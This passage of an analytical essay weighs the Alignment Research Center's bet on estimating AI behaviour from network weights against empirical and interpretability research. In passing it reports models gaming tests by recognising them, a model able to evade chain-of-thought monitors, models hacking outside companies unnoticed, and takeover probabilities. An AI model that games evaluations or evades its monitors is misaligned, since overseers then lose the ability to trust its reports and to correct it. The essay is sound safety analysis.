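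Another claim shows why ARC would need such checks. A reader who had worked on the contest posted a summary, written by Claude Fable, of a tool that supposedly explains ARC's 432-parameter network. The summary gives the network's accuracy as 0.953019 both when calculated from the weights and when measured by sampling, with a difference of exactly zero. Sampling has random error, and a sampled figure would need more than 100 billion runs to be reliable to six decimal places. The exact match suggests that both numbers came from the same sample, in which case the tool has not avoided sampling. The code is private, so outsiders can't check.

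The evidence from mathematics is stronger. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a paper on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by the same unreleased model. Many include proofs in Lean, a proof assistant. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (October 2026), OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors. Christiano told reporters in October that AI systems had made a decade's worth of progress in mathematics in a single month.

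Lean can check that a proof establishes a statement, but it can't check whether the statement is the one ARC needs. For example, ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", so a person, not a proof assistant, would have to read an estimator's algorithm and judge whether it is mechanistic.

Estimators for random networks are the part of the agenda best suited to automation. An estimator's error is easy to measure by running the network billions of times. But the contest shows that a model may tune its program to the test cases, so ARC would have to keep some hidden. Winer calls this work "extremely parallelizable" and suggests giving transformers to one academic, Turing machines to another, and a system from condensed matter physics to a third. ARC should be able to divide the work among AI systems in the same way. Real data, the choice of what to align a model to, and mechanistic anomaly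 detection are harder to delegate because ARC has not yet turned them into self-contained problems.

Suppose ARC had 20 years of work left at its present speed, 15 on well-defined mathematics and 5 on deciding what the problems are. AI that did the mathematics ten times faster would cut the total to 6.5 years. Even if the mathematics took no time at all, ARC would still need five years.

### Why not wait for better AI?

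Christiano gives several reasons for ARC not to wait for later AI systems to do all of this work, even if AI will soon do most of it. He thinks that if existing alignment methods break down, people will probably gain only months or years to find new ones, and that most of their attention will go to immediate threats. AI systems may still be poor at strategy and conceptual research, producing "slop" that looks good in the short term. People would then struggle to start any ambitious project they had not already organized into clear tasks. Even very competent systems might find it hard to split a long research project among many copies in a short time. People might also not understand a solution in an unfamiliar field quickly enough to trust it.

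He also doubts that waiting would reveal much about the problem. In 2016 he guessed that transformative AI might be a large neural network combined with simple mechanisms such as memory and attention, and trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for good results. He thinks this describes the systems of 2026 well, and he expects the changes between now and broadly superhuman AI to be smaller than those of the past ten years. If he is right, researchers can already work on the problem that superhuman systems will pose.

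These are good reasons to work now on the parts of the agenda that AI is likely to find hardest, such as defining structure and advice, but weaker reasons to spend scarce time on an estimator for one more random architecture, which a later AI might produce quickly. Winer answers that ARC still learns important lessons from every new architecture, so the routine mathematics may be how its researchers find the right definitions. This happened in 2025, when competing with sampling on particular problems gave ARC a clearer plan than years of working on definitions had.

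### Does automation favor ARC over its rivals?

AI assistance would improve ARC's position relative to other alignment research only if it sped up ARC's work more. This is plausible for the estimators, because developing them is mathematical work, and mathematics is where AI has recently made its most striking progress. Researchers can also test many of the estimators on small networks. Research on how large models behave, by contrast, often has to wait for expensive training runs, and its results can be hard to interpret.

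But much of that other research is writing software and running experiments, which AI systems also do increasingly well. The contest doesn't support ARC's case here either, since the models in the entry described above found it easier to improve sampling than to replace it. Nobody has measured how much AI speeds up either kind of research.

ARC also has to keep pace with AI developers, who use the same systems. If AI makes ARC's mathematics ten times faster but its conceptual work no faster, ARC's total in the example above falls from 20 years to 6.5. If AI also doubles the speed of AI development, a deadline ten years away moves to five. ARC would still be late, but by 1.5 years instead of ten. Its chances would improve most if its researchers could turn the remaining vague steps into exact problems before AI systems become good enough to solve them.

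## How does the bet compare with empirical alignment research?

While ARC tries to turn its vague steps into exact problems, most alignment researchers work directly on current AI models. The case for ARC depends on how likely their work is to fail, and on whether ARC would fail with it. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano sorts the large majority of current research into three categories and gives a reason to worry about each:

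- Shaping how models generalize: researchers adjust training to make good behavior in new situations more likely. Training-gaming could defeat this.
- Preventing malicious behavior: researchers build monitors and controls that would stop a takeover, or remove the incentives for one from training. This fails once people can't recognize malicious behavior even when somebody points it out to them.
- Detecting misalignment: researchers test models and look inside them for warning signs. This can succeed and still achieve little, because developers who find a problem must then fix it with methods from the other categories or slow down.

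Christiano guesses that there is a 20–30% chance existing methods break down before broadly superhuman AI, in the sense that developers could no longer get competitive work out of an AI system without it taking over. He doesn't derive the figure from data.

### Are there any methods to scale?

A commenter objected that there is hardly anything to break down. In the commenter's view, most so-called alignment research is reinforcement learning on tasks vaguely associated with good behavior, along with projects such as Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how its Claude models should behave. The commenter thought today's models behave much as one would expect if their developers had only tried to make them economically useful, and said supervision was so poor that models had hacked several outside companies for weeks before anybody noticed. The commenter saw no alignment technique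 in use that could plausibly scale further.

Christiano replied that he does count this everyday work, including having one model monitor another's traffic. He gave it a better chance of helping than the commenter did, but didn't think the difference was worth arguing about. The commenter then conceded that success was "not impossible". So two people who know the field well disagree widely about how likely this work is to succeed, and the case for a backup depends on that probability. If the commenter is right, a backup is needed more than Christiano thinks, but that doesn't make ARC's plan any more likely to work.

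Christiano also named one of the main arguments against working at ARC. He thinks the most likely situation is that existing methods could scale in principle, but an AI might still take over because developers applied them badly. He says technical people should, by default, work on reducing that risk.

He puts the overall chance of an AI takeover at roughly the same 20–30%. Suppose both figures are 25%, and half of all breakdowns end in a takeover because nobody finds a new method or agrees to stop. Breakdowns would then account for 12.5 percentage points of the takeover risk, and poor use of workable methods for the other 12.5. ARC's work mainly addresses breakdowns, although a method that worked would help in both cases.

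### Feedback from real systems

Empirical researchers can try their ideas on real models, and AI agents now do some of this work. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 that tried to fix ten alignment failures, including deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth). Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature, write a training method, train a small model with it for about half an hour, and receive a score on three to five benchmarks.

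For all ten failures, the agents' top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score on the benchmarks they worked with. On deception they closed 85% on average, while proposals from six experienced researchers closed 20%. That comparison favors the agents because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, and the agents' result is the best of about 150 attempts.

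The improvements may also have come with some loss of general ability. A method failed if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities, but the tests were too small to catch moderate losses. Instruction following got worse with all ten reported methods, and fell by 9.5 to 12 points with five of them. Chen and colleagues say their check rules out a collapse in ability but can't show that ability is unchanged.

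ARC also gets precise feedback, but only from random networks and a few tiny trained ones. Based on measurements, the empirical work is clearly ahead on this criterion.

The measurements cover only behavior that a benchmark or an automated audit can score, so a model that behaved well because it recognized the tests could score just as well. Chen and colleagues chose the failures they studied because public benchmarks already existed for them. They give eliciting latent knowledge, the problem ARC started from, as an example of a task too hard to supervise this way. An earlier Anthropic project came somewhat closer to ARC's concerns. Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that AI agents outperformed human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision.

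### Which methods keep working as models improve?

The agents' methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the ones they had practiced on. That is encouraging, but the practice models had only 2 to 7 billion parameters, so a trillion-parameter model would be more than 100 times larger than any of them.

A second experiment came closer to what developers will need, a weaker AI that can help align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an early version of Opus 4.8 from before most of Anthropic's alignment training. After training on about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the released model. But Sonnet 5 was only slightly weaker than Opus 4.8, scoring 156 against 158 on a general capability index, and it had been working to improve the score on that same audit. Nobody has tested whether the gains survive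 long reinforcement learning on other tasks, the kind of training that Christiano fears could produce models that seek reward.

Another existing method has become weaker. Many models reason in writing before they answer, and developers use monitors to check this chain of thought for signs of trouble. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the documentation for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, as reporting a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can do this compared with previous models. OpenAI adds that the model could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, but says these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to do so. It also says Astra is less likely overall than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate safety and security restrictions.

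This is one measured case of a safety method becoming less effective as models improve, the pattern Christiano worries about. It isn't a breakdown in his sense, because OpenAI still gets useful work from the model. ARC's plan would avoid this weakness, since an estimate made from the weights doesn't depend on what a model writes down.

But ARC has no evidence that its methods scale on trained networks. Readers of *Returning to ARC* also asked whether the plan would work for systems that keep learning after release, or for many agents interacting over a long time. ARC could in principle keep updating an explanation after release, as it hopes to do during training, but it would have to do so for every copy that learned something different.

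Any overall ranking of how well the approaches scale is therefore a judgment. Christiano's own estimates favor the existing methods. He gives them a 70–80% chance of not breaking down, and gives less than even odds that ARC can find explanations efficiently.

### The pragmatic turn in interpretability

ARC's closest rival is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what the parts of a network compute. Christiano calls its most ambitious form the largest exception to his three categories, especially when researchers want explanations strong enough to train a model against. He thinks people should assess this form the same way as ARC's agenda. Less ambitious interpretability work falls under the categories of detecting misalignment or shaping generalization.

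Late in 2025, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind dropped the ambitious goal of reverse-engineering whole networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that the team was disappointed with the field's progress, including its own, and had found that most existing techniques struggled with large models that act as agents and reason at length.

Its main example of wasted effort is the sparse autoencoder, an extra network that represents a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, in the hope that people can interpret each feature. The team spent much of 2024 on these, judging them largely by how accurately they reproduced the activity. Lower error looked like progress, but nobody could say how much it mattered. The team learned more from trying the autoencoders on tasks. It had predicted that a classifier built on a few interpretable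 features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. The autoencoders did turn out to be good at revealing things nobody had thought to look for.

Its main example of success comes from Anthropic's alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the rate of misaligned behavior unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognizing tests and behaved well to pass them. Researchers found a steering vector, a direction in the model's internal activity associated with believing it is being tested. When they subtracted it while the model ran, misaligned behavior rose to about 8%. The vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

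This is a good example of a useful partial success. The researchers understood very little of the model's internals, and the steering only partly suppressed its awareness of being tested, so 8% may not be the true rate. Google DeepMind also points out that it is hard to verify that such a change comes from removing the awareness rather than as a side effect of interfering with the model. Even so, Anthropic learned before release that its tests were misleading.

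The team now recommends choosing a concrete task that tracks some larger safety goal and can be done on a current model, then trying the simplest methods first. It also recommends that researchers who follow their curiosity check after a set period, ideally about two weeks, whether they have found anything that helps with such a task. Nanda (2025) made the same case in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, reports that Nanda considers the most ambitious vision of the field "probably dead".

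Some readers thought this gave up too much. In the discussion under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one argued that nobody can say in advance how a major breakthrough will pay off, just as Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had the theories. Another reader answered that the vast majority of progress comes in small steps, which could reduce the risk substantially without anyone "solving" alignment. The team accepts that undirected research may produce the most important insights and wants some of the field to keep doing it, but thinks too many researchers already prefer such work.

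*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects to how the pragmatic approach measures success. Interpretability takes extra effort, and if it has to beat methods that don't use the model's internals, the projects that survive will be those that did well on the task, whether or not they produced any understanding.

### The case for full understanding

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a personal essay from a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, defends the original goal of understanding a model's mechanisms. It compares pragmatic methods to fixing broken software by changing settings until it works. Such a fix may fail at any time, and nobody will know why. The essay argues that someone who understands the mechanism can better tell whether an alignment method will still work on a new kind of model, or at least get a warning before it fails.

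The essay also claims that ambitious work gives researchers good feedback. They can replace part of a network with their explanation of it and measure how much performance drops. They can also remove everything except the circuit, the parts that supposedly produce a behavior, and check whether the behavior remains. Every existing technique scores "precisely zero" on the strictest versions of these tests, so researchers use weaker ones.

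Empirical research has made measurable progress on the weaker tests. In 2022 researchers explained one simple behavior with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, components that move information between words, each with 64 channels. OpenAI's team has since explained behaviors of similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. The two results are hard to compare because OpenAI's team trained new models to have few connections, while the 2022 circuit came from an existing model. Google DeepMind sees no sign that models designed to be readable will become cheap enough to compete at the frontier. The essay's author hopes instead that readable small models will teach researchers how to interpret larger ones.

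A commenter gave a further reason to stay ambitious. If developers train a model to remove a warning sign that interpretability has found, the model may learn to hide the sign while keeping the problem. Using the sign only to choose between finished models slows this down, but any method that optimizes against a signal may eventually stop working. Full understanding might stay useful longer, because developers could find the cause and correct it. This prediction is untested, because no one has a full understanding yet.

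### Where ARC agrees and where it differs

ARC shares some commitments with both camps:

| | Pragmatic interpretability | Ambitious interpretability | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Solve a safety problem in a current model | Understand how a network works | Estimate behavior from the weights |
| Who uses the explanation | People | People | An algorithm |
| Test of success | Beating simple methods on a task | Keeping performance when the explanation replaces parts of the network | Matching or beating sampling |
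| Main objects of study | Frontier models | Mostly small models | Random networks and tiny trained ones |

Like the pragmatists, ARC came to think that it needed an outside measure of progress. It now uses sampling as that measure, so its errors can be interpreted in a way that the errors of sparse autoencoders could not. Google DeepMind would probably still object to the networks ARC studies. It asks whether success on a task would make researchers believe they were closer to the real goal, and it doesn't consider toy models reliably useful because researchers can too easily end up studying quirks that won't generalize. It also recommends waiting for more capable models when the available tasks are too limited, but Christiano sees little point in waiting.

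ARC agrees with ambitious interpretability researchers that a rough approximation is not enough. Christiano wants an "exhaustive fine-grained understanding", and he doubts that any interpretability method can provide one even for the tiny trained networks that ARC has failed to explain. The zero scores on the strictest tests are consistent with his doubt, although interpretability researchers did not run those tests on ARC's networks. Christiano considers ARC's approach significantly more likely to succeed than ambitious interpretability, but he calls this view biased and offers no measurement to support it.

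The main disagreement is over whether people must be able to understand the explanation, which ARC does not require. A critic of *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argued that no person could fully understand an advanced AI, because it absorbs so much of the world's detail. A person might look up only the details relevant to one question, but would still have to show that nothing elsewhere in the network invalidates the answer. ARC avoids the limits of human memory by giving the whole explanation to an algorithm.

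Leaving people out doesn't remove the problem of hidden structure. The critic had once hoped that heuristic arguments could make people's answers much more reliable, but lost confidence because of how real networks behave. In self-repair, for instance, other parts of a network compensate when researchers disable one part. The parts aren't independent, so ARC's explanation would have to capture the connection between them.

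Giving up readability also makes a partial success less useful. Someone who understands a tenth of a model may notice a hidden goal or find a direction to subtract from its activations. An unreadable explanation of a tenth of the model's structure may help nobody, since the other nine tenths could make the estimator wrong. Hilton has argued that ARC's best hope for partial success is a general theory of heuristic arguments that is useful for something else. One reader of *Returning to ARC* also warned that compact explanations of how AI systems perform mental feats might help developers build more efficient AI. Pragmatic interpretability has already helped with an audit of a released model and ARC's work has not yet done so, so the existing evidence favors the empirical approach on this criterion too.

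### Would the bets fail together?

Christiano's strongest argument for ARC concerns correlated failures among existing methods. Detecting misalignment doesn't fix it, so existing methods fail roughly when both shaping generalization and preventing malicious behavior fail. If each had a 25% chance of failing and the two were independent, both would fail about 6% of the time. For both to fail 25% of the time, either each would have to fail about half the time or the failures would have to be linked. Christiano says the bets within each category are highly correlated.

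Recent results give some evidence that current alignment methods share weaknesses, but they don't measure how often the methods would fail together on a superhuman system. Sonnet 4.5's ability to recognize tests made Anthropic's existing alignment tests misleading all at once. The automated researchers also produced less variety than their number of attempts suggests. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and on power seeking, 95% trained it on preferred and rejected responses. They did change techniques on two other failures when something else scored better.

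ARC would be a useful addition because its main risks are different. Compact explanations may not exist, or no algorithm may find them in time. Ambitious interpretability would probably fail in those cases too, since it also has to recover the structure that training creates. But if ambitious interpretability fails, ARC is less likely to fail too, because an algorithm might find and use structure that no person could follow.

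Pragmatic interpretability needs much less than a complete explanation of the model. It can work as long as a few useful signals remain visible inside it. If training taught models to hide those signals, steering would fail along with the behavioral tests it is supposed to correct. A method that could account for everything the model had learned would then be far more useful than it is today.

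## What is the bet worth?

How much ARC adds as a backup depends on how likely it is to succeed. People who know the work from inside have published three estimates, which run from about zero to one in five:

| Source | Date | Estimate | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Summer 2026 | About 10% | ARC achieves its most ambitious goals in time |
| ARC staff, according to Matolcsi | 2025 | Usually 10–20% | The ambitious plan succeeds |
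| Matolcsi | 2025 | About 0% | The ambitious plan succeeds |

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano lists the goals behind his figure:

- ARC can find explanations for trained models automatically and efficiently.
- The methods also work for models trained on real-world data.
- The explanations give estimates good enough to answer questions that sampling can't, but that should be easy for anyone who understood the model.

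ARC would have to do all this before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers obsolete. The 2025 estimates didn't include this deadline and were for an older version of the plan, so the two 10% figures don't refer to quite the same event.

If Christiano's other statements amount to a 90% chance that explanations exist and a 40% chance that ARC can find them efficiently if they do, the chance of both is 36%. For his overall estimate of 10% to hold, the rest of the plan, including meeting the deadline, would have to work out about 28% of the time. That is optimistic for steps ARC has barely begun, unless AI does most of the work.

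None of the three estimates comes from a neutral source. Christiano founded ARC, people who believe in a plan are more likely to stay and work on it, and Matolcsi left because he didn't believe in it. Funders might be more detached, but none seems to have published an estimate. The EA Forum's *Alignment Research Center* page records that ARC had received over $260,000 from the foundation Open Philanthropy by July 2022, but the amount doesn't show how likely the foundation thought success was.

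### From 20% to 19.6%

Christiano estimates that ARC's work over the next few years would cut the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent, for example from 20% to 19.6%. That reduction of 0.4 percentage points is a 1 in 250 chance that the work prevents a takeover.

If ARC has a 10% chance of success, an average gain of 0.4 percentage points means that success lowers the risk by 4 points, a fifth of the total. This is an upper limit, because Christiano's 0.4 also includes some smaller benefits of ARC's work. The 4 points also exclude any reduction that would have happened without ARC. If a working method would halve the risk, removing 10 points, then a net gain of 4 points means that somebody else would have found the method in time anyway in 60% of the cases where ARC succeeds.

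A fifth may not be too low, even though Christiano says ARC's method would cut the risk by a lot. Developers could apply the method badly, as he fears they will apply existing ones, or reject it because of its cost.

The table repeats the calculation for other inputs. Only the 0.4 is Christiano's figure. The rest is multiplication, not anybody's published estimate.

| Chance of success | Success removes 1 point | Success removes 4 points | Success removes 10 points |
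|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.1 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 20% | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2 |

Doubling either input doubles the result, so the more disputed one, the chance of success, matters more. Matolcsi accepts the stakes and wrote that a 10–20% chance of success would make the project clearly worth working on. The other input can't exceed 20 points, five times the figure that Christiano's example implies, but it could be far lower if AI systems would soon find the same method without ARC's help.

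The calculation also assumes that ARC is as likely to succeed where people need its method as where they don't. This may be too optimistic. If networks turn out to have tidy structure, ARC's search is more likely to work, but so is ordinary interpretability. Suppose ARC's chance is 10% overall but only 5% in the cases where existing methods fail. If all of its benefit comes in those cases, the bet is worth half the value in the table.

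### Does a small chance oblige anyone to work at ARC?

Matolcsi worried that his figure of about 0% might sound overconfident, but he kept it because, given the stakes, any higher number would "Pascal-mug" him into working at ARC. In the thought experiment behind the phrase, an unarmed mugger asks for your wallet and promises to return tomorrow with an enormous reward. If the reward is large enough, even a one-in-a-billion chance that he is honest makes handing over the wallet look like a good bet. Most people conclude that the reasoning is flawed.

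Part of Matolcsi's argument is sensible. If he had raised his estimate only to sound modest, readers would have learned nothing about ARC from it. People also can't reliably distinguish a 1% chance from a 0.01% chance, although a bet with the smaller chance is worth a hundredth as much.

But the probability should depend only on the evidence, not on what it would oblige him to do. The argument also leaves out his other options. High stakes make a small chance of success valuable anywhere, not only at ARC. When he published his criticisms, he was working at the European AI Office, which oversees the EU's rules for the most capable models. If good regulation could also prevent a takeover, he was choosing between two small chances and was not obliged to choose ARC's.

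The Alignment Research Center (ARC) lists five full-time researchers. If its chance of success is 1% and success would remove 4 percentage points from the risk of a takeover, each researcher's average share is 0.008 points, or one chance in 12,500 of preventing a takeover. Anyone who can reduce the risk by more elsewhere should go there, even if ARC's chance is above zero. If the team's best alternative would lower the risk by 0.05 points, ARC is the better choice only if its chance of success is above 1.25%. If the alternative would lower the risk by 0.2 points, the threshold is 5%.

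A 1% chance is too large to count as a Pascal's mugging. People insure their homes against fire, which is less likely than that in any given year. An outsider also has good reason not to put the chance at zero, because two well-informed people disagree about it. Someone who thinks Matolcsi is three times as likely as Christiano to be right about ARC should give it a 2.5% chance, which makes the bet worth about 0.1 points.

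### How few people work on it

The online review of AI safety research estimates that the equivalent of 1 to 10 people work full-time on the agenda it lists as *Heuristic explanations*. Such a small number helps ARC's case, because the first few people on a problem usually each add more than the hundredth.

Christiano argues that if every safety project with similar resources were as promising as ARC, some would succeed and the risk would fall greatly. On his numbers, about 35 projects would halve the risk if each independently removed 2% of what remained. With five researchers each, that is about 175 people. If ARC's chance of success is 1% instead of 10%, halving the risk would take nearly 350 projects and about 1,700 people. Even that might compare well with some other research, since nobody has shown that current alignment work halves the risk for every 1,700 people.

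In these figures, one researcher's time counts the same as another's, which is least accurate for Christiano. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, appointed him to its board and to the committee that oversees safety and security across the company. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation one day a week. He can therefore do some of his other valuable work while running ARC, but ARC doesn't get all of his time.

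### What if the plan only partly works?

Matolcsi sees a decent chance that ARC's work will produce some neat technique, as interpretability research produced sparse autoencoders. That comparison sets a modest standard for success, given Google DeepMind's disappointment with sparse autoencoders.

Such by-products matter most to people who doubt the main plan. Suppose ARC has a one-in-five chance of finding a technique that lowers the takeover risk from 20% to 19.8%. That chance is worth 0.04 percentage points, as much as a 1% chance of full success, so somebody who gives ARC a 1% chance of full success would double their estimate of its value. Somebody who accepts Christiano's figure of 0.4 points shouldn't add anything, because it already includes benefits of this kind.

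Matolcsi considers research somewhat useful but suboptimal if its value depends on the by-products of a plan that is unlikely to succeed. He thinks ARC's staff agree, and would work on something else if they were as pessimistic as he is. He also says that if the plan fails, people should judge ARC's results by the standards of ordinary interpretability and not hold ARC's ambition against it.

Hilton's hope for a general framework of heuristic arguments doesn't depend on the full plan succeeding or on a lucky by-product. If the plan fails because ARC runs out of time, the framework might still help others, but if it fails because of learned facts, the framework would lose most of its uses in alignment too.

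### Could success speed up AI?

The worry that ARC's explanations could help developers build more efficient AI has some basis in ARC's own work. Wu and colleagues hope that analytic methods could estimate a network's performance much more efficiently than sampling does, wherever someone can define the inputs and the scoring exactly. Their examples are board games, formal mathematics and simulated physical environments. Developers would want more efficient training in all three for reasons unrelated to preventing catastrophes.

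So far there is little sign of this, and the one small training experiment was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. ARC's plan for large models would also add to the cost of training.

Partial success is the greater worry, because ARC could end up with a method that makes AI cheaper to train but not safer. An estimate can speed up training if it is accurate on average over ordinary inputs. That is easier to achieve than accuracy about events that almost never happen, which is needed to prevent a rare catastrophe.

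For example, using invented numbers, if success also added 1 point of risk by bringing dangerous AI closer, its net benefit would fall from 4 points to 3, and the bet's value from 0.4 points to 0.3. A further 20% chance of a partial success that added 1 point of risk and did nothing for safety would reduce the bet's value to 0.1. ARC could limit such harm by keeping its methods private, but it has published its code and offered prizes to anyone who improves on it.

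### Finding out by 2027

Christiano says that if ARC fails, there is a significant probability that it will find out within 6 to 12 months. He published this in a post after the attack on Hugging Face that it mentions became public in July 2026 and before he joined OpenAI's board in September, so that period ends in the first nine months of 2027. He also committed to making ARC's research his main focus for six months.

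Learning early that the plan has failed would reduce the time spent on the bet. Suppose ARC intends to work for three years and has a 10% chance of success, but would recognize half of its failures after one year and stop. The expected length of the work is then 2.1 years instead of three, so the expected risk reduction per year of work is about 40% higher.

Outsiders could watch for several results:

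- An estimate of the accuracy of AlgZoo's 432-parameter network that matches sampling. The Alignment Research Center wrote that fully understanding models with a few hundred parameters probably has to become "pretty easy" before anyone can fully understand a large language model.
- One fully understood example of turning learned structure into advice. Winer of the Alignment Research Center has already said that continued failure here would be a bad sign.
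- Evidence that the cost of finding explanations grows no faster than the cost of training.

Christiano has also described a sequence of chess problems that would make a good public test. In the easiest, both sides play random legal moves from a given position, and ARC has to estimate White's chance of winning more accurately than it could by playing out games. Christiano thinks this is probably very tractable, and that the method should be no more complicated than the rules of chess. ARC would then turn to NNUE, the small neural network that the chess program Stockfish uses to evaluate positions, and explain why its scores correlate with the results of these random games. He estimates that this would be about halfway to explaining a language model. Failing at the first problem would be a particularly bad sign, because it contains no learned structure.

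The White-Box Estimation Challenge is a weaker test because it uses only random networks. AIcrowd calls methods for trained networks the "ultimate goal, and remarkably hard". A win for mechanistic methods in Phase 2 would therefore be little evidence for the main bet, but a loss would be more informative because the networks were chosen to suit those methods.

As of mid-November 2026, ARC had not reported on any of these tests on its blog, where the newest post was Winer's overview from June. If nothing has appeared by the autumn of 2027, that won't prove the agenda has failed, because ARC could reasonably ask for more time. If one method fails these tests, ARC can try another. It would be more decisive to find a counterexample, such as a small network whose training ARC had watched from the start but for which no explanation of the permitted length would help. ARC expects to grow rapidly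 within months, so the bet will probably become more expensive before ARC has most of these results.
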